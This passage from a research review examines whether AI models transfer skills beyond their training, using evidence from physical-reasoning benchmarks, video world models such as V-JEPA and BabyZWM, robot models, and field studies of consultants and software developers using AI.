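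AI systems can also give a right answer for the wrong reason, which can't be seen from accuracy scores alone. Mitchell's group asked three models to solve simple ARC-type puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which people couldn't have used because they saw coloured grids.

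### The Animal-AI environment

Beyret and colleagues built Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory, so that AI researchers could run experiments like those of comparative psychologists. The arena is a square 40 units wide, with realistic gravity and collisions. The agent is a ball one unit across that sees through a single camera and can roll forwards or backwards and turn on the spot. Green and yellow balls serve as food, and touching a red ball or a red zone ends the attempt with a penalty. Researchers can build mazes, detours and hiding places from walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, and can switch off the lights to test whether the agent remembers the layout.

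The test collection has 300 tasks in ten categories, from fetching visible food to using objects as tools. Beyret and colleagues report that people score close to 100% and that some animals have passed versions of most of the tasks. Roundworms can solve some of the easiest tasks, but only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest. The researchers kept the tasks secret during a 2019 competition, in which developers could train their agents in any arena they liked. Halfway through, the best entries scored around 40% and did worst on tasks that test abilities such as object permanence.

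The environment also makes it easy to measure transfer. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on mazes with a 2×2 layout and another in arenas with randomly placed walls. They then tested the best agent of each kind on four types of maze:

| Test maze | Success after practice on 2×2 mazes | Success after practice with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3×3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
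| Circular | 41% | 39% |

Maze practice put the first agent 35 percentage points ahead on the practised type, but only 8 ahead on the most similar new type and 2 on the others. Almost none of its maze-specific learning carried over to circular mazes. But these agents learned only from a few simple arenas, so we can't infer from their results how much a language model transfers from its far more varied training.

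### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) connected three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to Animal-AI in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. A model receives a picture of the arena and replies with a short command. "Go" moves the agent a number of units, "Turn" rotates it by a number of degrees, and "Think" lets the model write down its reasoning. The software carries out the command and returns a new picture.

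In an invented example of a hiding task, the first pictures show a green ball rolling behind a wall five units ahead of the agent. The ball stops five units beyond the wall.

1. The model writes that the ball must still be behind the wall, although it can no longer see it.
2. It turns the agent 45 degrees to the right.
3. It moves the agent 7 units forward, which takes it past the end of the wall.
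4. It turns the agent 90 degrees to the left, and the ball comes into view.
5. It moves the agent another 7 units and touches the ball, which ends the task with a reward.

A model without object permanence would have no reason to go behind the wall once the ball was out of sight. But a model that tracks the ball's exact position can still fail, because the software rounds turns down to a multiple of 6 degrees. A requested turn of 45 degrees becomes 42, and after 20 units that 3-degree error puts the agent about one unit off course. This is the agent's own width and may be enough to miss a small ball.

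Mecattaf and colleagues gave each model four tasks from each of the ten categories, with three attempts at each task. They compared the models' results with those of 59 children aged six to ten, who did the same 40 tasks, and with those of the ten best agents entered in the competition. The models completed some tasks in the two easiest categories, fetching food and choosing between rewards. They succeeded only occasionally in the categories for spatial reasoning, unfamiliar surroundings and hidden objects, and scored close to zero in most of the harder categories. The children did better than the models in every category. The models never beat the competition agents, although they matched them in a few categories where both did badly.

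Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but the test conditions make this uncertain. Each model received only one picture after each command, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss a ball that came into view during the turn. The children and competition agents could adjust their movements continuously. The models could also send at most 30 commands per task and began each task with no memory of earlier tasks, whereas the children could learn from all 40 tasks.

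The sample was also small. With 12 attempts per category, a model with a true success rate of 20% would score zero about 7% of the time, and more often if its three attempts at a task tended to have the same result. Adding a worked example to the prompt made little difference overall, but it raised GPT-4o's score on the obstacle tasks to the lower end of the children's range, which suggests that some of its earlier failures came from unfamiliarity with the controls.

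The models tested date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that later models can explore an unfamiliar game world and work out its rules, at least on a flat grid.

### Questions about pictures and videos

More recent tests avoid the problem of controls by asking models about pictures and videos. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoreCognition, a test of 12 concepts from developmental psychology. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses videos of possible and impossible events filmed in a simulator. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and developmental tests.

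| Test | Date of results | Task | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | 2025 | 1,503 multiple-choice questions | 87.0% | o1, 74.9% |
| IntPhys 2 | 2025 | Judge whether events in 1,012 videos are possible | 96.4% | V-JEPA 2, 57.5% |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 388 puzzles, such as tracing a line through a tangle | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% |

CoreCognition tested the most models, 230 in all. One object-permanence question uses a video of a ball under one of several shuffled cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. On questions about permanence, o1 scored 57% and people scored 88%. On taking another person's point of view, it scored 55% and people 92%. But it nearly matched people at mechanical reasoning and beat them on tool use, with 98% against 92%. (Choosing the right tool from a list of options is of course much easier for a language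 model than using one.)

This roughly fits the training-target account, since text contains many more descriptions of tools and machines than of what happens to a hidden ball. Li and colleagues also found that larger models did better at the more advanced skills, but that size helped less, or not at all, with most of the early ones. However, seven of the 30 models in their main results table show a different pattern. QVQ-72B, for example, scored 83% on taking another's point of view but only 31% on recognising intentions, where most other models did well. These seven models come from several developers, so one possible cause is a difference in how the researchers ran the tests.

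Li and colleagues included the kind of control Mitchell recommends, pairing 45 questions with altered versions that looked similar but had the opposite answer. For instance, a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance might be changed to one that really narrows. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary questions but worse than chance on the altered ones. These models had apparently learned the usual answer for such pictures and weren't using the details of the particular picture.

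IntPhys 2 builds a similar control into every scene. In one, a ball rolls down a path that a brick sometimes blocks. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, and can suddenly change direction only if it hits the brick. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd.

Guessing gives 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting video, did only slightly better, and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' typical performance because each is the best of several runs. The human score also overstates individual accuracy because it comes from a majority vote among three people. If their errors were independent, individuals who were right 89% of the time would produce a majority score of about 96%, and 89% is still far above the models' scores.

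The BabyVision puzzles test careful looking more than physics. Adults scored 89.5% at following a line through a tangle, while GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13.2%. In a pilot study, Gemini scored about 20% below six-year-olds overall. These results predate the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so they may understate what current systems can do.

### Whether missing practice explains the failures

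The training-target account predicts low scores on these tests, but low scores could also result from poor vision, the lack of a body, the lack of memory between tasks, or an unsuitable answer format.

Poor vision clearly contributes to some of these failures. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box search, some models did well with text but failed completely with images. Mitchell's group found that models sometimes stated the correct rule for a puzzle shown as an image, then failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. Poor vision may also explain much of the gap on BabyVision. But it can't explain every failure, because the car-wash question involves no image.

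Training targets may also partly explain poor vision. Developers train models on many captioned images, and captions rarely describe the path of one line through a tangle. A model could therefore learn to recognize what captions mention and little else.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters on pictures of block towers. In one task, it had to judge whether a tower was stable. In another, it had to say how far to move a displaced top block sideways to centre it. A third task was the same except that the displaced block lay on the floor beside the tower. For the two moving tasks, an answer that produces a stable tower earns

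20e^(−d²)

where d is the distance from the ideal position, so a perfect answer earns 20. The table gives the average rewards after reinforcement learning on 10,000 pictures:

| Trained on | Judging stability (maximum 1) | Centring the top block (maximum 20) | Centring the floor block (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.94 | 10.6 | −0.4 |
| Centring the top block | 0.79 | 20.0 | −0.2 |
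| Centring the floor block | 0.50 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

The model became nearly perfect at each task it practised, but after learning to centre a block from the floor, it scored nothing when centring one already on top of a tower. The two tasks differ only in where the block starts, which changes the correct numbers. Some ability carried over between judging stability and centring the top block, two tasks that used the same set of pictures.

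Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could accurately predict a tower's stability from the model's internal activity, so poor vision can't easily explain this result. The model had the necessary information but lacked a way to use it for a new task. This is some of the clearest evidence for the training-target account, though it comes from one small model with extremely narrow training. Training on hundreds of different physical tasks might produce much more transfer, as the middle position predicts.

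**The lack of a body** is a popular explanation because children learn by handling things. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared the model that learned by trial and error with one that only imitated correct answers, and neither transferred reliably to new tasks. But the trial-and-error model made only one move per picture and never saw the tower fall, so its training was very little like playing with blocks. The chicks are better evidence against this explanation, since they could judge which screen hid an object they had never touched. Their brains had evolved to control bodies, though, so the experiment shows only that an individual animal doesn't need much practice.

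**The lack of memory** probably lowered the scores in Animal-AI, where the models started each task with no memory of earlier ones. It also affected ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did much better with a harness that preserved its reasoning. IntPhys 2 requires memory within a single video, because the crucial event happens while an object is out of view. Language models can take in only a limited number of frames, and if those frames miss the event, even perfect knowledge of physics won't help. But a lack of memory can't explain errors on BabyVision, where the whole puzzle stays in view.

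**The answer format** can also hide an ability. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained the model to move a block both sideways and upwards, it often still gave two numbers on a task that required one. Its average reward was 5.4 across all answers and 12.8 across those in the correct form. Li and colleagues found that describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, so models sometimes had knowledge they weren't using. Chen and colleagues let image generators answer some of the BabyVision puzzles by drawing on the picture, which helped with tracing lines and spotting small differences, but the results remained unreliable.

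A better test format doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small programs, called probes, to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos using the internal activity of several video models. The probes were right only about 55% to 68% of the time, even though the models didn't have to produce an answer. The information wasn't easy to find, though it may have been present in a form the probes couldn't read.

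No single explanation covers all of these results. Poor vision and awkward controls explain a good deal of the failure on tests with images, but the block-tower experiment shows that what a model learns from practice can be very narrow even when it has the information it needs. Li and colleagues' data also partly support the general-ability account. Across their models, scores on most of the early concepts rose with scores on 26 public benchmarks, though scores on intuitive physics and taking another's point of view had little relation to them.

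These skills are also becoming training targets. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million examples about hidden and solid objects for training models that generate video. Once developers train on such data, a high score on a test of object permanence will no longer be good evidence that the skill transferred from other training.

### Whether animals are general

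The comparison with animals assumes that their abilities are general. Researchers have looked in animals for the kind of general factor that psychologists find in people. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, such as finding a route and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their performance.

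The wider evidence is weaker. In a 2020 analysis of 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found an average of 0.185. With five tests, the first component would then explain about 35% of the variance, compared with 20% if the tests were unrelated. Correlations are much higher in people, and higher still in the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied. But a general factor only describes how individuals differ, so these correlations don't show that language models are far more general than mice. Most of those models couldn't reliably identify which cup a ball was under, whereas a mouse can find its way around a house.

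Many animal skills are also specialised. Clark's nutcracker has an unusually good memory for places but not for colours. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, whereas rats that received an electric shock avoided the light and noise. The rats learned quickly, but mainly the connections that would have been useful to their ancestors.

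These results weaken the argument that models must lack general intelligence because they fail at things a cat can do. A model that can't track a hidden ball lacks an important skill, but cats owe much of their success at this to evolution, so it doesn't show that a cat's mind is more general.

Animals can still transfer what they learn. In experiments published in 1949, Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects and food always under the same one. At first the monkeys needed many attempts to learn which object was right. By the end they chose correctly on the second attempt more than 90% of the time, because they could tell from the first attempt which object covered the food. Practice on many varied problems had taught them a method that worked with objects they had never seen, much as people who hold the middle position expect of models.

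A similar experiment would be a fairer comparison than most of the tests above. Researchers could give a model a long series of small physical puzzles with unfamiliar objects, let it remember the results, and count how many attempts it needed to solve each one. The count would depend less on what evolution or pretraining had supplied, especially if the puzzles followed invented physical laws that neither animals nor models had encountered.

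## Models trained on video and robot data

If language models are bad at tracking objects because their training never rewarded it, training that does reward it should remove the weakness. Researchers have tried this with models trained on video and robot recordings. Success would support the view that models are weak at what their training didn't reward, but it would be evidence of transfer only if the test included something absent from training, such as a new object, room, robot or task.

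### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) is a family of models from Meta, based on a proposal by Yann LeCun. During training, the model receives a short video clip with large blocks hidden. It predicts a representation of each hidden block, which is a list of numbers that describes the content more abstractly than pixels do. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the colour of every point, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

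The model has three parts. An encoder f turns the visible part of the clip into a representation. A predictor p uses this to guess the representation of the hidden part. A second encoder g, which sees the whole clip, computes the representation that the predictor should have guessed. Training reduces the total difference between the two:

loss = | p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part) |

If both encoders produced the same numbers for every video, the loss would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training updates g only by moving its parameters slowly towards those of f, for example 1% of the way at each step. The encoder then does best by keeping information that helps predict the rest of the clip, such as the path of a moving ball, and dropping details that don't, such as the leaves.

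### Detecting impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at events that break their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for V-JEPA. The model sees the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the next ones. Its "surprise" is the difference between this prediction and the representation of the actual next frames. The researchers compare two nearly identical videos, one of which is impossible, and count the model as right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

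V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, 66% on GRASP, which covers more concepts, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. These comparisons are rough because VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos from V-JEPA, and the language models had to identify the impossible video in words. Gemini did not choose a video in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

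Scores also varied by concept. The table gives averages for five smaller V-JEPA models trained only on tutorial videos:

| Concept | Test | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
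| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

On GRASP, the models were not clearly better than untrained networks at three concepts: that objects keep their colour, that they can't pass through each other, and that they move when something hits them. They also failed InfLevel-lab's gravity and solidity tests, which require a model to remember from an earlier scene whether a container has a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may have done poorly on collisions and solidity because such interactions are uncommon in its training videos, which would fit the training-target account.

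The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on 128 hours of tutorials still scored over 70% on every IntPhys concept. A model trained on a slightly larger collection of short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

### Harder tests of the same knowledge

The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials did well on IntPhys but not on IntPhys 2, the later test on which V-JEPA 2 did little better than guessing. IntPhys 2 covers similar concepts but adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural hiding places. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) ran four video models on it. The model trained on tutorials scored 54%, and a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on about 1.73 million hours of video scored 52%.

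Results on GRASP are also fragile. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reported a score of 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, while Garrido and colleagues reported 66%. For each concept, Garrido and his team chose the number of opening frames that gave the best score, which may explain part of the difference. In *Time-JEPA*, further training on video raised the model's score to 55.6%, and its score for hidden objects from 56.5% to 65.9%.

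A high surprise score may not be caused by a violation of physics. On IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for videos in which an object vanished or appeared from nowhere and 0.56 for the physically possible versions, so nearly all of the surprise came from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that averaging over a whole scene makes it hard to tell whether the impossible event caused the difference in surprise.

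Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 with simulated videos of a falling ball. The ball fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Physically, it should stop only if there is a platform. The model's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. The model therefore seemed right about the gap but was wrong about the platform, where a ball that passed through solid material produced less prediction error than one that landed. The model did contain a little information about physics. A probe of its internal representations separated possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a pixel-predicting model.

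These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the training-target account, which implies that more than a million hours of video should have filled the gap. Its defenders can reply that V-JEPA's target was still wrong. The loss is an average over everything in the video, and whether a ball behind a screen still exists affects only a small part of it, much as counting letters barely affects a language model's loss. This reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any failure could be attributed to a slightly wrong target.

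### How much an infant sees

Looking-time experiments have found signs of object permanence in five-month-old infants. At 10 waking hours a day, an infant that age has had about 1,500 hours of visual experience. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites studies that report object permanence in newborn chicks, which have had far less. The table assumes 12 hours of light a day for a week-old chick and 16 waking hours a day over 20 years for an adult.

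| Learner | Hours of visual experience | Compared with the infant |
|---|---|---|
| Chick at one week | 84 | 0.06 times |
| Infant at five months | 1,500 | 1 |
| Adult at 20 years | 117,000 | 78 times |
| V-JEPA, smallest training set | 128 | 0.09 times |
| The same, counting repeats | 263,000 | 175 times |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1,730,000 | 1,150 times |

The answer depends heavily on whether repeated viewings count. The smallest V-JEPA training set contained less than a tenth of the infant's experience, but training went through it about 2,000 times, for a total of 30 years of video. Infants may also replay experiences in memory, and nobody knows how often. The answer also depends on the test. The people who scored 96% on IntPhys 2 were not infants, so V-JEPA 2's training amounted to about 15 times their experience, compared with 1,150 times an infant's. The model still did little better than chance.

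An hour of video is also less informative than an hour of life, because infants choose where to look, and they push and drop things to see what happens. Su and colleagues tested whether models lacked the child's point of view by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that models may also need a record of the child's own movements, though 472 hours is less than a third of what the five-month-old has seen.

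A different learning method can get much more from such recordings. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BabyZWM on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, equal to about three months of one child's waking life. The model sees one whole frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. Because the first frame shows what things look like, the visible part of the later frame mainly adds information about how they have moved.

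BabyZWM scored close to 100% in most categories of a new test in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. V-JEPA 2 did too after its usual training, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's videos. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as the full version on most tasks. BabyZWM predicts pixels, so the advantage Garrido and colleagues found for predicting representations doesn't seem to hold in general.

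The test was fairly easy, however. It showed the model where the hand would end up, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. It also didn't cover object permanence, because BabyZWM has no memory beyond two frames. But V-JEPA 2 and BabyZWM were trained on the same recordings of childhood and had no evolutionary history, so neither training data nor evolution can explain the difference between them. At least some of the gap between models and animals may therefore come from the learning method, as Sutskever suggested, in addition to whatever evolution supplied.

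Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without innate knowledge of objects. Their IntPhys results show this for simple scenes, but they don't show that animals learn the same way. A week-old chick has had so little experience that its brain probably starts with a good deal of useful structure.

### Video models on tasks they weren't trained for

A model trained to predict video might also solve other visual problems, just as language models trained to predict text learned to translate and answer questions. Aw and colleagues tested this with BabyZWM. To find the outline of an object, they shifted one small patch of it in the input and checked which other parts of the picture the model moved with it. In an image of a cup on a table, the handle should move with the rim and the table should stay where it is. BabyZWM did about as well on this task as several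 systems trained on labelled outlines, though not as well as the best one. It also judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, using two images taken from slightly different positions.

This is real transfer, because nobody had trained the model on outlines or distances. But the researchers devised the procedure for applying what the model had learned to each task, whereas a person shown the same picture needs only to hear the question.

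Video generators come closer to this, because they accept instructions in words. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tests Google's Veo 3 by giving it an instruction and having it generate an eight-second video. For example, one could give it a picture of a maze and ask for a video of a mouse walking to the cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese without crossing a wall, the model has solved the maze, even though it was trained to produce realistic videos.

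The paper argues that video models are becoming general tools for vision, much as language models did for text. However, a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the paper acknowledges that for some tasks the solution probably comes from this rewriter. A correct video is therefore evidence about the video model only if the language model can't solve the same problem by itself. A generator's training videos may also include mazes and similar puzzles with their solutions. Garrido and colleagues write that existing video generators have an incomplete understanding of physics, so a convincing solution to one puzzle doesn't imply reliable knowledge of how objects behave.

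### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning from video helps a model control a robot. They first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, which contains no robot commands. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current camera image and a possible movement, and predicts the representation of the next image.

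To reach a goal, the system needs a picture of the desired result.

1. It computes the representation of the current image and of the goal picture.
2. It tries out hundreds of possible movements in the predictor.
3. It chooses the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

Each decision took about 16 seconds. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with objects that were also new. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded movements. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, whereas V-JEPA 2's new predictor used about 23,000. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 attempts:

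| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | Octo, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 15% | 75% | 70% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% | 65% | 10% |

With 20 attempts, a result of 65% is compatible with a true success rate between about 41% and 85%. Picking up and placing an object looks easier than grasping alone, even though it includes grasping. Chance may be part of the reason, but for this task the system also received pictures of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so it didn't have to plan the order of the steps. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

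The arm was the same model as in the training recordings, so only the rooms and objects were new. Even so, 62 hours is very little practice, about as long as an infant is awake in six days. What the encoder had learned from ordinary video probably carried over to controlling the arm. Sutskever's example of a teenager learning to drive is a rough human parallel.

The comparison with Octo can't confirm this, because the two systems also choose their movements in different ways. Training on more video isn't enough by itself. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, to the same robot data. In one of the laboratories it never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos needed four minutes per decision and considered only a tenth as many movements at each stage as V-JEPA 2,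 so its poor results may partly reflect the computation needed to generate detailed video.

### Robot models built from language models

Most of the best-known robot systems start from a language model. In July 2023, Google did this with RT-2. It took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Developers call the result a vision-language-action model. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. Some later systems represent movements as tokens, so that next-token prediction can cover both words and actions.

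Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, tested a 2025 model built with this approach in three real homes that were absent from the training data. According to *π0.5* (2025), the robots consistently put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, despite unfamiliar objects and room layouts. However, the company had set out to teach the model to tidy bedrooms and kitchens.

Its successor, π0.7, was tested on larger changes. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Physical Intelligence says that experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot. The model had been trained to fold on other robots, so the robot was new but the task was not.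 A single π0.7 model also matched separate specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, so covering many tasks didn't noticeably weaken its performance on each one.

Google DeepMind has been developing similar models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model in July that controls a robot's whole body, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more dexterous and reliable successor in November. Greater dexterity is commercially useful, but it doesn't measure transfer because it could come from more training on the same tasks.

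π0.7's most publicised task, putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new to a model. The robot succeeded in 5% of attempts without instructions and 95% with human guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). Physical Intelligence found only two training recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. In the public recordings, The Decoder found a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task with a different object. Physical Intelligence considers the recordings quite different from what its own robot did, but concedes that its training data are too large and varied to say with certainty which tasks are new.

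The company also argues that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces. This is close to the middle position, and to the explanation that o1 handled rare tasks by combining steps it already knew. But in the sweet potato task, a person chose the pieces and their order. The 95% figure mainly shows that the model could carry out short instructions in an unfamiliar combination, and the 5% figure is the better measure of what it could work out on its own.

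Language pretraining presumably helps a robot understand a request such as "find something to open this bottle with" when its recordings contain no bottle openers. If so, practice on text transfers to physical work, as the general-ability account predicts. But the robot recordings for π0.7 also came with written descriptions of each step, which would teach a model to connect words with movements even without much prior knowledge of language. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of the descriptions, researchers would have to train two models on identical robot data, one pretrained on text and one starting from random parameters, then test both on objects that appear only in the pretraining text.

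Tests of physical understanding without a robot are equally ambiguous. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that began as a general vision-language model and then trained on human demonstrations, robot recordings and simulations. Its developers report that it averaged 72.5 on 28 benchmarks of physical understanding, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that targeted practice let a small model catch up with a leading commercial one. But Astra is a general-purpose model, so its score also supports the view that capability comes from general intelligence, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar questions.

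Language pretraining hasn't replaced training on robot data, since every system described here that moves an arm also learned from robot recordings. Robot models also don't make full use of the knowledge in their language models. Exame reports that π0.7 can't make toast from a single command and needs guidance at each step, although Gemma 3, the language model inside it, could presumably list all the steps.

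## Performance in paid work and other uses outside tests

Success at paid programming fits both accounts, so performance on work that models have had less training in is more informative. But results at work are harder to interpret than test scores because they also depend on the people who use the model, the information they give it, and what their company does with the output.

### Consultants with GPT-4

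*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. When the tasks suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't.

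The 19-point drop doesn't show how often AI harms consultants' work, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked the task for its difficulty. The drop reflects both GPT-4's ability and the consultants' judgement, since they could have rejected a wrong answer. The researchers sorted the tasks by how well GPT-4 could do them and didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so the experiment shows that the model's usefulness was uneven, but not that its training targets caused this.

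One common explanation for the unevenness is that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in code and mathematics. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues this in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, and he thinks writing lacks such feedback. But much of the work that GPT-4 improved in the experiment was writing, so human raters' preferences may be good enough feedback for some kinds of writing.

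The consultants also couldn't see in advance which tasks would suit the AI. In Gans's model of scattered known points, this matters more than average performance suggests. If the gaps between known points alternate between 2 and 8 units, the average gap is 5. But 80% of random tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average gap a user encounters is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8. A benchmark that sampled every gap equally would therefore make the AI look more reliable than users find it. A user who could see the gaps would use the AI only in the short ones.

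### Writing code and releasing software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so this is an unusually favourable case.

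Some of the increase could have come from other changes at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use hadn't changed. This gave a smaller gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which averaged over the whole period after adoption, gave gains of about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was clearly different from no effect. They think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

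The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also didn't undo a larger share of their changes. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the new code was.

The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain wasn't clearly different from zero. The company's oldest code is in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. A defender of the training-target account could argue that models were trained more on the newer technology. Old code may also depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would make it hard for any newcomer to work with. He and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology it used.

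*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of the work, closer to the customer. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

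| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with equal weights,

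output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the supply of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

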